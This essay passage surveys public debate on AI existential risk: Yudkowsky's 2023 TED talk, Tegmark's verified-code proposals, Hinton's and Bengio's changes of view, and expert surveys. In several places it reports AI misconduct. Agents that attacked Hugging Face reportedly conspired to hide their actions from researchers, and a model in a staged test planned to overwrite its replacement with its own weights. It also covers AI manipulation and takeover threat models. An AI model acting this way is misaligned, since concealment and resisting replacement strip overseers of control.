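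In December 2023 Tegmark called for a ban on AGI that lacks provable safety bounds, or "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared the ban to the rules for selling drugs. Regulators approve drugs based on trials rather than mathematical proof, so the comparison supports only the demand for quantitative bounds.

### Verified code in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI systems could now prove existing code correct in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. In what he calls "vericoding", a person writes only the specification and the AI system writes both the program and the proof. He reported vericoding success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

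Even the 27 per cent success rate is more useful than it looks, because the checker rejects the failures and the system can try again. But these results don't resolve Mayer's objection, because somebody had already supplied the specification in every case.

Tegmark said that he and his collaborators were also verifying the messaging app Signal. Where attackers depend on software bugs, such work could make break-ins harder, including attacks by AI agents like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. It is still far from producing a verified superintelligence. In 2026 the leading AI companies were still selling the neural networks themselves, which Tegmark wanted them to stop deploying once the networks became powerful enough.

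Tegmark used another rocket example to explain why. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly to the space station, Tegmark said, nobody would put Bengio on board to steer. They would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it. Mayer had objected that researchers could extract only very simple methods from neural networks. Tegmark replied in 2025 with a conjecture that more intelligent systems will be able to turn a larger share of their knowledge into code, as people can and cats can't. If he is right, this extraction will work best when the network is already close to superintelligence. He and Omohundro had acknowledged in 2023 that an AI system might need to reach AGI before it could explain itself this way, and that some researchers thought this would be too late.

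## Eliezer Yudkowsky's TED talk of 2023

Unlike Tegmark, who presented a plan for making superintelligence safe, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a TED audience in April 2023 that nobody had one, and that if companies went ahead anyway everyone would die. This was the strongest claim any of these speakers made. He also had the fewest formal credentials, with no degree and no career in machine learning. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment, and said he had worked on the problem since 2001.

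### A late invitation

The 2023 TED conference ran from 17 to 21 April in Vancouver. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky opens by saying that he learned only on Friday that he needed to be there, so he had "no slides, six minutes". According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, Anderson told the audience that TED had invited Yudkowsky just days before to add a more urgent voice. An attendee writing for VC Cafe noticed that Yudkowsky read the talk from his phone.

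Anderson's questions take up nearly half of the ten-minute video. Yudkowsky spent part of his talk listing things he would have explained if he'd had more time.

### The argument

Yudkowsky began by claiming that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do. He called them "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" that developers nudge towards better performance until they start working. Developers can read all of these numbers but can't work out from them how the system reaches an answer.

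People with much stronger credentials say the same. Stuart Russell told the US Senate that engineers used to build AI from components they had designed, and could usually predict how it would behave, but that deep learning instead makes small adjustments to billions or trillions of parameters (CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023)). The policy researcher Helen Toner told a TED audience a year after Yudkowsky's talk that experts say they don't understand AI "and neither does anyone else" (*How to Govern AI*).

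Not knowing how something works doesn't make it dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Yudkowsky therefore also had to claim that training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intended. Developers reward answers that people like, which he compared to pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. He said this would not produce a mind that still wants nice things once it is smarter than its trainers. He had no time to defend the claim and told listeners to look up his essay "List of Lethalities".

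Yudkowsky feared that developers, unlike King Midas, wouldn't even get what they asked for, because a system can score well in training while aiming at something else. In a well-known example, researchers trained a network to recognise skin cancer from photographs, but doctors had often put a ruler beside a suspicious growth, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Looking for rulers scored almost as well as looking for cancer because the two gave similar answers in the training photographs.

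His third claim was that people would lose a conflict with a smarter machine, even though nobody can say how. He said he couldn't predict the moves that the chess program Stockfish would make against a member of the audience, because then he could play as well as Stockfish, but he could predict that Stockfish would win. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed scenario, but chess players start with the same pieces, and a beginner would beat Stockfish if it were missing enough of its own. The comparison therefore assumes that the machine has enough power in the world to compete with people, which Booch had denied.

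Finally, Yudkowsky said there might be no second attempt at alignment. He thought people could probably solve it with unlimited time and retries, the way scientists usually solve problems. But he argued that an AI system intelligent enough to be truly dangerous would differ from everything developers had tested, and that if their methods failed on it, nobody would survive to correct them.

Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that AI smarter than humanity would arrive after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

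### Anderson's questions and the proposed ban

Anderson asked how an AI system might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky compared the question to sending the design for an air conditioner back to the 11th century. People might be able to build it, but the cold air would surprise them because they didn't know the law relating temperature and pressure. He then mentioned extreme powers of persuasion and a synthetic virus that made people easier to persuade, but said that the further he went, the harder he would be to follow.

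Anderson also asked why a machine without envy or anger would harm anyone. Yudkowsky gave the standard reply about instrumental goals. He said that if any of a machine's goals has no limit, even one as pointless as making tiny molecular squiggles, the machine can always use more material. It might kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

Yudkowsky said he had no realistic plan. His "best bad take" was an international ban on large training runs. Governments would have to track sales of AI chips, monitor every data centre, and risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one in a country that had not signed, and he had written of air strikes in a 2023 essay for *Time*. He said a six-month pause, which an open letter had recently called for, would not be nearly enough. He didn't expect governments to agree to the ban, though milder proposals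 to slow development had gained support by 2026.

Anderson told him that some people in AI feared he could become a destructive figure, and asked where he drew the line. Yudkowsky replied that only states and international agreements could work. He had not proposed violence by individuals, and he said the "killer argument" against it was that it would fail. Listeners worried about extremists might have preferred a moral objection as well as this practical one. He also said that all international agreements ultimately rest on force. Many trade and climate agreements rely mainly on mutual benefit, but a ban on training would be harder to sustain that way because a country could gain a lot by cheating.

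### Whether developers can control what they train

The most detailed technical criticism came from Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and the AI researcher Nora Belrose. Pope had already published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview. He wrote it partly because optimists tended not to engage with pessimists' specific arguments. Later that year he and Belrose published an essay, "AI is easy to control". According to Byrnes, who was much more pessimistic, the essay put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent (*Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*).

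Their answer to Yudkowsky's first claim was that developers can control a system without understanding it. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes every parameter according to a simple rule:

new value = old value − step size × slope

A parameter's slope is how much the system's error would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Calculus gives the slope for billions of parameters at once, so training can adjust every part of the network. An employer or a dog trainer can only reward behaviour and hope that the brain changes in the right way. Pope and Belrose called this kind of network training a "white box" method, and Belrose argued that it would work on many kinds of AI besides language models.

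This is a good reply to the claim about inscrutable matrices, but it doesn't deal with the ruler. If two goals produce the same error on every training example, the slope doesn't push the network toward the right one over the other.

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that good behaviour so far proves little. Evolution shaped squirrels to reproduce, and they haven't invented birth control, but that is no evidence about what they would do if they became much smarter. Evolution also shaped humans to reproduce, and they did invent it. Soares also said the essay confuses knowing what people want with caring about it.

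Pope replied underneath that Soares had only skimmed the essay and had misunderstood it. He and Belrose were claiming that networks can easily learn human values and connect them to their decisions, so networks should become aligned before they are capable enough to destroy civilisation. Pope also thought that drawing conclusions about machine learning from evolution was only slightly less absurd than studying dairy products to learn about cheesy humour. Evolution doesn't adjust the connections in an animal's brain one by one, the way gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters.

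Pope is right that the squirrels prove nothing about neural networks. But the ruler example comes from machine learning, so Yudkowsky's worry doesn't depend on the analogy. Researchers did notice the ruler, though, and could correct the fault. Both sides can accept that training sometimes goes wrong, but they disagree about whether developers will find out in time.

### The argument from a first attempt

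Yudkowsky cared so much about retries because they can greatly raise the chance of success. In a hypothetical case where a team has a 30 per cent chance of getting a design right on each try, its chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. His argument, like Harris's claim that people have only one chance, depends on developers learning too little about a superintelligence from weaker systems.

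The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the warnings would come early. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he quoted Rodney Brooks's prediction that people would meet "quite annoying" machines, and then "really grumpy machines", long before any truly malevolent one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were a warning of roughly this kind, since developers could study what had gone wrong.

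Soares accepted that developers would learn from weaker systems, but he doubted that the lessons would carry over to stronger ones. Newton's mechanics passed every test for two centuries and still failed at very high energies. He argued that scientists' first theory of artificial minds will probably have a similar flaw, which they will discover when a system first has a real opportunity to overpower them. Rehearsing that moment in a simulation might not help, because a clever system may be able to tell that the opportunity isn't real. Soares also feared that research into how networks work would make AI more capable before it made AI safe.

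One way around this problem is to use each generation of AI to help align the next, so that no step is very large. A commenter in the discussion of Byrnes's post thought there were reasonable hopes for this approach, but couldn't accept an estimate of the risk below 1 per cent without a concrete proposal. The commenter's concern, which seems fair, was that systems might behave well until they received tasks too difficult for people to oversee, then turn on their makers. The first-attempt argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who is very confident of success, but it doesn't show that alignment will fail, because nobody knows how different the dangerous system will be from the last safe one.

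### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case at much greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, but "it" refers to superhuman AI built with anything like present methods. According to the summary in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), they argue that AI capability is not limited to the human level and that developers "grow" neural networks without being able to inspect the networks' plans. They conclude that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself.

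The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that the only question for a reviewer was whether this claim was true. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book gave little evidence for it and relied on vague theory, parables and analogies. They were defending their own AI work against critics who said it would destroy the world, so they had a stake in the debate, as Yudkowsky and Soares did.

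Their complaint is partly right. Nobody can observe a superintelligence before it exists, and a theory that predicts good behaviour until the last moment can explain any amount of good behaviour. But researchers can already test some of the steps, such as whether training installs the intended goal in today's systems, or whether a system acts differently when it detects a test. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends the book against another critic, who drew conclusions from current language models, by arguing that the book's underlying arguments already answer him. It concedes that these answers can be hard to find in a short, non-technical book.

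Some critics rejected Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe but shared much of his alarm. One reviewer who called himself a rosy optimist still put the odds of catastrophe at one in fifty and urged readers to work on alignment. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", much as Yudkowsky had said at TED in 2023. IBTimes Australia also reports that Yann LeCun and other critics regard such percentages as gut feelings, and nobody has shown how to calculate one.

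### Choi and Marcus on the same stage

Two academics, Yejin Choi and Gary Marcus, addressed the same audience shortly before Yudkowsky. Choi was a professor of computer science at the University of Washington and had won a MacArthur Fellowship for her research on common sense in AI. She told Pandolfo, in *Yejin Choi*, that the award vindicated her for choosing a subject others had advised against. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and now professor emeritus at New York University. TED lists Choi's talk at about 16 minutes and Marcus's at about 14.

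In *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi argued that making models larger would not be enough to give them common sense, just as making a tall building slightly taller would not get anyone to the Moon. She illustrated this with questions she had put to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. She reported that when asked how long 30 items of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, it wrongly answered 30 hours. Asked how to measure six litres with a six-litre jug and a 12-litre jug, it gave a long series of pourings that ended with an empty jug.

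Choi also worried about AI objectives. She used Bostrom's example of an AI system that turns people into paper clips, and pointed out that a rule against killing humans would still let it kill all the trees. She proposed teaching AI norms and values from open data that anyone could inspect and correct, and using smaller models so that a few companies didn't control the technology. She made a similar case for smaller models in *Common Sense* (2023), a keynote at a database conference.

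Anderson objected that recent progress had felt much faster than adding an inch to a building. Choi agreed that scale had brought real learning, but said nobody knew whether it would be enough. Her caution has held up better than her examples, since leading models now solve such puzzles easily.

In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) was mostly concerned with misinformation. He showed that AI could invent convincing news stories, and he called for a global, neutral non-profit to govern the technology. He also wanted to combine neural networks with systems that reason by explicit logic. A year later, in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024), he judged that the "realists", Choi and himself, had held up better than the optimists or Yudkowsky, the pessimist. He was right that unreliable models had disappointed their users. But he was assessing his own talk, and Yudkowsky had given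 no date for the catastrophe he predicted, so one year without it was weak evidence against him. Zuckerman (2025), in *Govern or Be Governed*, reports that Marcus was still criticising the industry's faith in scaling in October 2025.

### Argument and credentials

Yudkowsky's case shows that a speaker without a degree can get a serious hearing. Russell and Hubinger also make his claims about opacity and the lack of a plan, so listeners did not have to take his word for them. Pope was a student when he wrote the most detailed reply, and he and Soares debated gradient descent and evolution, not credentials.

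Credentials matter more for Yudkowsky's near-certainty because a listener can't check it in the same way. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that his forecasting record doesn't justify special trust in him, because some of his older predictions were wrong and others look overconfident.

Reactions to the talk were mixed even among people who shared his concerns. In the online discussion *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one anonymous admirer called him "the reason I'm in this field" but a poor speaker, and feared that he would be a devastating public face for the movement. The comment suggests that his writing had persuaded at least one person to take up technical work, even though he held no university post. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, an attendee wrote that he seemed to be grieving already. The attendee found none of the AI developers on stage particularly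 trustworthy despite their expertise, perhaps because of their commercial interests.

This evidence cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the speaker. Yudkowsky made a more extreme claim than Choi or Marcus, in less than half the time and with almost no preparation, so any difference in how people received him could have several causes. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reports that most of the audience raised their hands when asked if AI excited them, and most did so again when asked if it scared them. Nobody recorded what they had thought beforehand. TED did not run a fair test, which would give one script to several speakers, assign listeners to them at random and measure their opinions before and after. The talk may also have added to Yudkowsky's credentials, since Hachette Book Group now lists his TED appearance in his author biography.

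## Geoffrey Hinton's lectures and Ilya Sutskever's TED talk of 2023

Ten days after TED's 2023 conference ended, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and had come to see AI as a threat to humanity. He was harder to dismiss as an outsider than Yudkowsky, because he had spent decades developing neural networks and had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for that work. In October Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former doctoral student and then chief scientist of OpenAI, told a TED audience that a very powerful AI might "want to go rogue". Unlike most of the earlier speakers, Hinton and Sutskever had helped to build the technology they were warning about.

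Hinton and Sutskever had both signed the mild open letter of 2015, but by 2023 Hinton was talking about the end of humanity. He had changed his mind partly because of a Google project unrelated to safety.

### From Google to Cambridge

Hinton was 75 and a vice president at Google when he left the company. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said he left partly because of his age and partly because his view of digital intelligence had changed. He had long believed computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but he no longer did.

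Hinton first explained this to the *New York Times*. Two days later, on 3 May, he spoke at EmTech Digital, a technology conference. The programme entry for his half-hour session, MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), had advertised his thoughts on "the hype surrounding AI". Instead he told the audience, "I'm sounding the alarm." He said he wished he had a remedy to offer. He didn't accuse Google of doing anything wrong, because he thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made the development of AI inevitable.

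Hinton gave his technical argument at greater length in Cambridge on 25 May, in a public lecture titled "Two Paths to Intelligence". The university's engineering department organised it with two research centres, one of which, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published the abstract as *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). He used the same title for a talk at a computational linguistics conference in July. In *Two Paths to Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) promised a short history of neural language models and a comparison of digital and biological intelligence.

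In an October lecture at the University of Toronto, he guessed that AI systems would take over, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. At Oxford the following February, he was slightly more hopeful about their character. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports his view that a digital intelligence should be less prone to religion and war than people are, because it is immortal and doesn't evolve. He still doubted that anyone could stop a superintelligence that wanted control.

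### Two ways to build a learning machine

Hinton traced his change of mind to an attempt at Google to design language models that used much less power. In an interview quoted in nbaradar's notes page *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that while working on analog models he "began to fully realize the advantage of being digital".

An ordinary digital computer separates software from hardware. The same program gives the same result on any suitable machine, but this requires precisely made chips and a lot of energy. An analog computer can use the physical quirks of its own parts to calculate, as a brain does, and needs far less power, but what it learns is tied to those parts. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A new machine can learn from an old one only by imitating its outputs, which he described as slow and painful.

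Digital copies have a much faster method. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Identical copies can pool their learning in four steps:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads different data and calculates how to change its weights to do better on that data.
3. The copies average these changes.
4. Every copy makes the averaged change, so they are identical again.

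For each weight, with *n* copies, the rule is:

new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + changeₙ) / *n*

If one copy of a model would raise a weight by 0.04 and another by 0.02, both raise it by the average, 0.03. Hinton joked that this averaging was "very democratic" in an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Developers already train large models in a similar way, with many chips working on different data at once. When each copy takes one step of gradient descent on an equal share of the data, the average of their changes equals the change a single copy would make in one step on all the data.

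People can't share knowledge by averaging their brains, because a connection in one brain has no counterpart in another. They have to use language instead. At EmTech, Hinton said that if he learned a lot about quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be "a long, painful process".

### The trillion weights and the sentence

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his later talks. A large model might have a trillion weights. If it stores each one in 16 bits, a full exchange of weights contains:

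10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

Dividing by 100 gives 160 billion sentences. Someone speaking one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 25,000 years to say them all.

Hinton's figures vary from talk to talk. In the lecture summarised by Stellar Moments, two copies share only a billion bits. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he put the advantage at millions of times.

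| What the copies exchange | Bits | Equivalent in sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A billion bits | 10⁹ | 10 million |
| A trillion weights, one bit for each | 10¹² | 10 billion |
| A trillion weights, 16 bits for each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 160 billion |

The last figure is 16,000 times the first, too wide a range to treat any of them as a measurement. They also compare two different quantities, the estimated information in a sentence (100 bits) and the size of a file (16 trillion bits). By file size, a three-megabyte photograph would equal 240,000 sentences, though most people could describe it in two or three.

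A copy also can't pass on more than it has learned. Suppose 10,000 copies each read a different page of 30 sentences. By Hinton's measure, a page contains about 3,000 bits, so together the copies gain at most 30 million bits, or 300,000 sentences, however many bits they exchange. A person hearing one sentence every five seconds would need 17 days to take them in. The copies do it in one of the many steps of a training run. This advantage is far smaller than 160 billion to one, but it still supports Hinton's main point, and it grows with the number of copies.

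The method works only between copies of the same model, so models from two rival companies would have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do. Hinton's statement that whenever one model learns something "all the others know it" describes training better than everyday use, because a chatbot doesn't normally change its weights while it talks to a customer. Information from one conversation stays there unless the developer uses it in later training.

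### What faster sharing doesn't show

Hinton thinks digital systems may also learn better than people, apart from the advantage of having many copies. He told the television journalist Scott Pelley, in an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more. He took this to suggest that they had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". He suggested that this was backpropagation, which he had spent much of his career on. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and gradient descent uses the result to adjust the weights. In the Cambridge abstract, he wrote that backpropagation works much better at large scale than anything yet found for analog hardware.

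A simpler explanation is that the chatbot has been trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. People can learn to speak from a tiny fraction of that, so a fair test of which learns better would compare them after the same amount of experience. Sutskever has since said, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. If he is right, the copies are sharing large amounts of rather shallow learning, which can still make them very capable if there is enough of it.

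The ratio doesn't measure goals either. Averaging weights spreads what each copy has learned to all the others, so if a model had a dangerous goal, every copy would have it. A developer who found the fault could also correct it in every copy at once, which nobody can do with people.

### From learning to control

Hinton therefore needed more steps to argue that fast learning could lead to loss of control. At EmTech he said that people are born with motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but AI systems are not. His "big worry" was that someone would give them the ability to create their own subgoals, which he said some versions of the technology already had. He argued that a system with this ability would soon learn that getting more control helps with almost everything else. This makes control an instrumental goal, as Bostrom had said in his TED talk eight years earlier.

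Hinton said that AI systems could learn to manipulate people from all the novels ever written and from Machiavelli, and that people wouldn't notice. A system with no direct control over anything could still persuade people to act for it. If so, Booch's plan to unplug a dangerous machine might fail, because the machine could persuade people not to unplug it. That is possible, but the amount of text a system has read is weak evidence of how well it can manipulate people who are on their guard.

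Hinton's sharing argument supports only the first step, that machines may soon be much more intelligent than people, and his expertise is most useful there. The later steps mostly repeat the philosophers' argument from 2015. A listener who had rejected that argument then would have to ask whether Hinton had added any evidence about goals or only his reputation.

Hinton gave a more careful version in September 2026, in an interview with the *Atlantic* reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). He said that a moderately intelligent system might get rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide, as in Russell's example, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. This concedes a good deal to Steven Pinker, who had doubted that a brilliant machine would make such an elementary mistake. Hinton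 still worried that a system that understood the request perfectly might take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". He said that present systems mainly aimed to achieve whatever goal people gave them, not human well-being.

Hinton's example this time was the attack on Hugging Face in July. He said the agents' task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they also learned to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. This is better evidence than he had in 2023, because the agents chose steps nobody had asked for, but it doesn't show that a system would pursue control of people in general.

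### Sutskever's reason for hope

Sutskever recorded his talk on 17 October 2023. In November, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The talk appeared online after the dispute had become public, and TED's description of the video mentions it. The talk itself, recorded earlier, contains no hint of the dispute.

Sutskever defined AI as "digital brains inside large computers" and predicted that they would one day be as good as human brains or better. As a small child, he had found his own consciousness strange and disturbing, and he hoped that building an intelligent computer would help to explain it. As an example of what AGI could do, he described a computer doctor that would have read all the medical literature, have billions of hours of experience and cost very little. He said it would make today's healthcare look like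 16th-century dentistry.

Sutskever spoke briefly about the dangers. He said that every good use of AGI would have a corresponding bad one, that an AGI could help build its successor, and that a very powerful one might go rogue. He was working on ways to ensure that it would never want to, but he didn't describe any of them. He spent more time on the problem that other companies might not take every precaution, even if OpenAI did.

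Sutskever argued that fear would make rivals cooperate. A year earlier, he said, hardly anyone outside the field had talked about AI, and now everyone had spoken to a computer that understood them. As AI improved, more people would see how dramatic AGI would be and "how much trepidation is appropriate". Companies and perhaps governments would then become "unprecedentedly collaborative" out of self-interest. As evidence, he said that the leading companies had begun to work together on safety in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that OpenAI had said for five years that it would help another company instead of competing if that company were far ahead when AGI was very close.

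The prediction depends on companies' fear of disaster growing faster than their incentive to race. Suppose a company expects to gain 10 by racing ahead of its rivals, and racing adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost it 300. The expected cost is 6, so it races. If it comes to believe the extra risk is five points, the expected cost rises to 15 and it does better to hold back. But more powerful AI is also worth more, and if the gain from racing has meanwhile risen to 20, the company still races. A purely self-interested company would also ignore the losses of people outside it, who would suffer most of the damage from a disaster.

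At EmTech, Hinton had called it naive to expect companies and countries to stop developing AI, but he thought that everyone was "in the same boat" and should be able to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover.

### Rivals in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Mediafax's Romanian report *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* says that he proposed a three-stage plan and committed Anthropic to the first stage without waiting for anyone else. Ma reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and SpaceX backed his call. This is close to what Sutskever had predicted, since the heads of competing companies had seen what their systems could do, become more worried, and said so together.

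At the end of that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company has more reason to keep such a promise if it believes its rivals will keep it too, but the accord gives it little protection if they don't.

The companies have kept competing. In a November interview with the *Guardian*, Hinton complained that they were still releasing increasingly powerful models to win market share. Știrile ProTV's account of that interview, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, notes that American companies are also competing with China. Sutskever has left OpenAI and started another competitor, Safe Superintelligence.

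Sutskever was therefore right about the direction in which AI companies' statements would shift, and partly right about their actions. Agreeing to admit auditors is a form of cooperation, but much less than he described in 2023, when he imagined a company dropping out near the end of the race to help whoever was ahead.

In remarks quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, Hinton said he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman understood the risks but would "rather have the money". He can't know what they care about, and Altman had insisted in September that the world should trust his company to do the right thing. Even a well-meaning chief executive has to worry about falling behind, so an outsider doesn't need to settle which of them is right about Altman's character.

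Hinton wanted an independent regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give the regulator good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He mentioned thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and 1960s, to show why suing a company afterwards isn't enough. This standard is weaker than the provable safety Tegmark demanded. A drug trial measures harms that happen often enough to count, so a similar trial of ordinary length could easily miss an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to take control.

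### Yoshua Bengio's change of view

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind about AI risk a few months before Hinton's announcement. LeCun still disagrees with both of them. In a TED talk of 8 April 2025, Bengio described trying ChatGPT in January 2023 while his grandson played nearby. He realised that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, and that human-level systems might be a few years away instead of decades or centuries. Nobody knew how to ensure that such systems would not turn against people.

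Two months later Bengio signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. "As you can guess, nobody paused," he told the audience (Bengio (2025), in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). He and leading executives from the AI companies then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he gave evidence to the US Senate. He described himself as the world's most cited computer scientist, but said that people still seemed to hear just "another apocalyptic prediction".

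Bengio's account of changing his mind is unusual because he had known the argument for years, having signed the 2015 letter. He credits a working system, Hinton credits a research project, and neither mentions a public talk. Two people can't represent a whole field, and people's memories of why they changed their minds are unreliable. But if these accounts are right, the two best-known converts needed evidence that the technology might arrive soon more than a better explanation of why it might be dangerous. Surveys taken before and after May 2023 are a better guide to whether other researchers followed them.

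By 2025 Bengio could support his arguments with experiments. He was most worried about agency, the ability of AI systems to plan and act. He cited a study in which the length of tasks that AI could complete had doubled every seven months, and METR has since reported a faster rise. He also described a test in which a model read that a new version would replace it. In its written reasoning, the model planned to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights.

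The test is a striking illustration of an instrumental goal, and it partly addresses Andrew Ng's old complaint that researchers had nothing to examine. But the experimenters staged the situation, so although the result shows that a model can form such a plan, it is weak evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary work.

In a lecture published two weeks later, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed as a remedy a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without acting or pursuing goals in it. Researchers could use it to advance knowledge, and developers could use it to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions. Such a system avoids the step in Hinton's argument where the machine creates subgoals. However, it would have to understand what a cleverer agent was doing, and companies would still sell agents because customers want work done.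 Bengio also called for regulation, which would be necessary if the safer design proved slower or more expensive.

### Ten per cent

On 9 September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. He replied that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026)). He thought it would be very foolish to put the chance at only 1 per cent, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*).

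According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, Hinton once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and by the time of the interview perhaps ten or less. He expected countries to cooperate eventually because none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he wondered whether they would do so in time.

Later that month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that Hinton's usual range of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin 2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This doesn't address Huang's complaint that the number has no basis, which Hinton had more or less admitted to the BBC, though it is a good answer to someone who thinks 10 per cent is small enough to ignore.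 Huang has an obvious interest in the answer because his company sells the chips. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, so his warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, but that doesn't improve his estimate.

The interviewer's question had come from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers spoke in measured terms to the press but expressed fear in private. Outsiders can't check what unnamed people said in private, but Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was "correct", and he had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing his employer. Their testimony is good evidence that some of the people who build these systems are frightened, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, and it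 doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

Constantin reports that Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists on 13 October in calling for a global organisation that would decide how developers must contain models with hacking abilities and would keep a record of failures. Such a record would be useful whatever the true probability is, because it would replace some guesswork with countable cases.

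Hinton has also made a forecast that people can check much sooner. *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reports that he expects a large incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems. Hinton compared the attack on Hugging Face to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and said the next event would be more like Chernobyl, though he thought people would recover from it and finally pay attention. If no such incident has happened by the end of 2027, the forecast will have been wrong, and it will be a better example of a failed prediction than any Huang gave in September.

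## What machine learning researchers said about the risk, 2016 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have both explained why they changed their minds about AI risk, but they are two people in a field of many thousands. The best evidence of what other researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It has kept nearly all its questions the same, including one about an argument of Stuart Russell's, so the results show how opinion in the field has shifted, though they give much less information about why.

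### The four surveys

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of publications, so it doesn't choose the experts itself. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, which raised the number of invitations from about 4,300 to about 20,000. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, Grace says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that the project pays people to take part.

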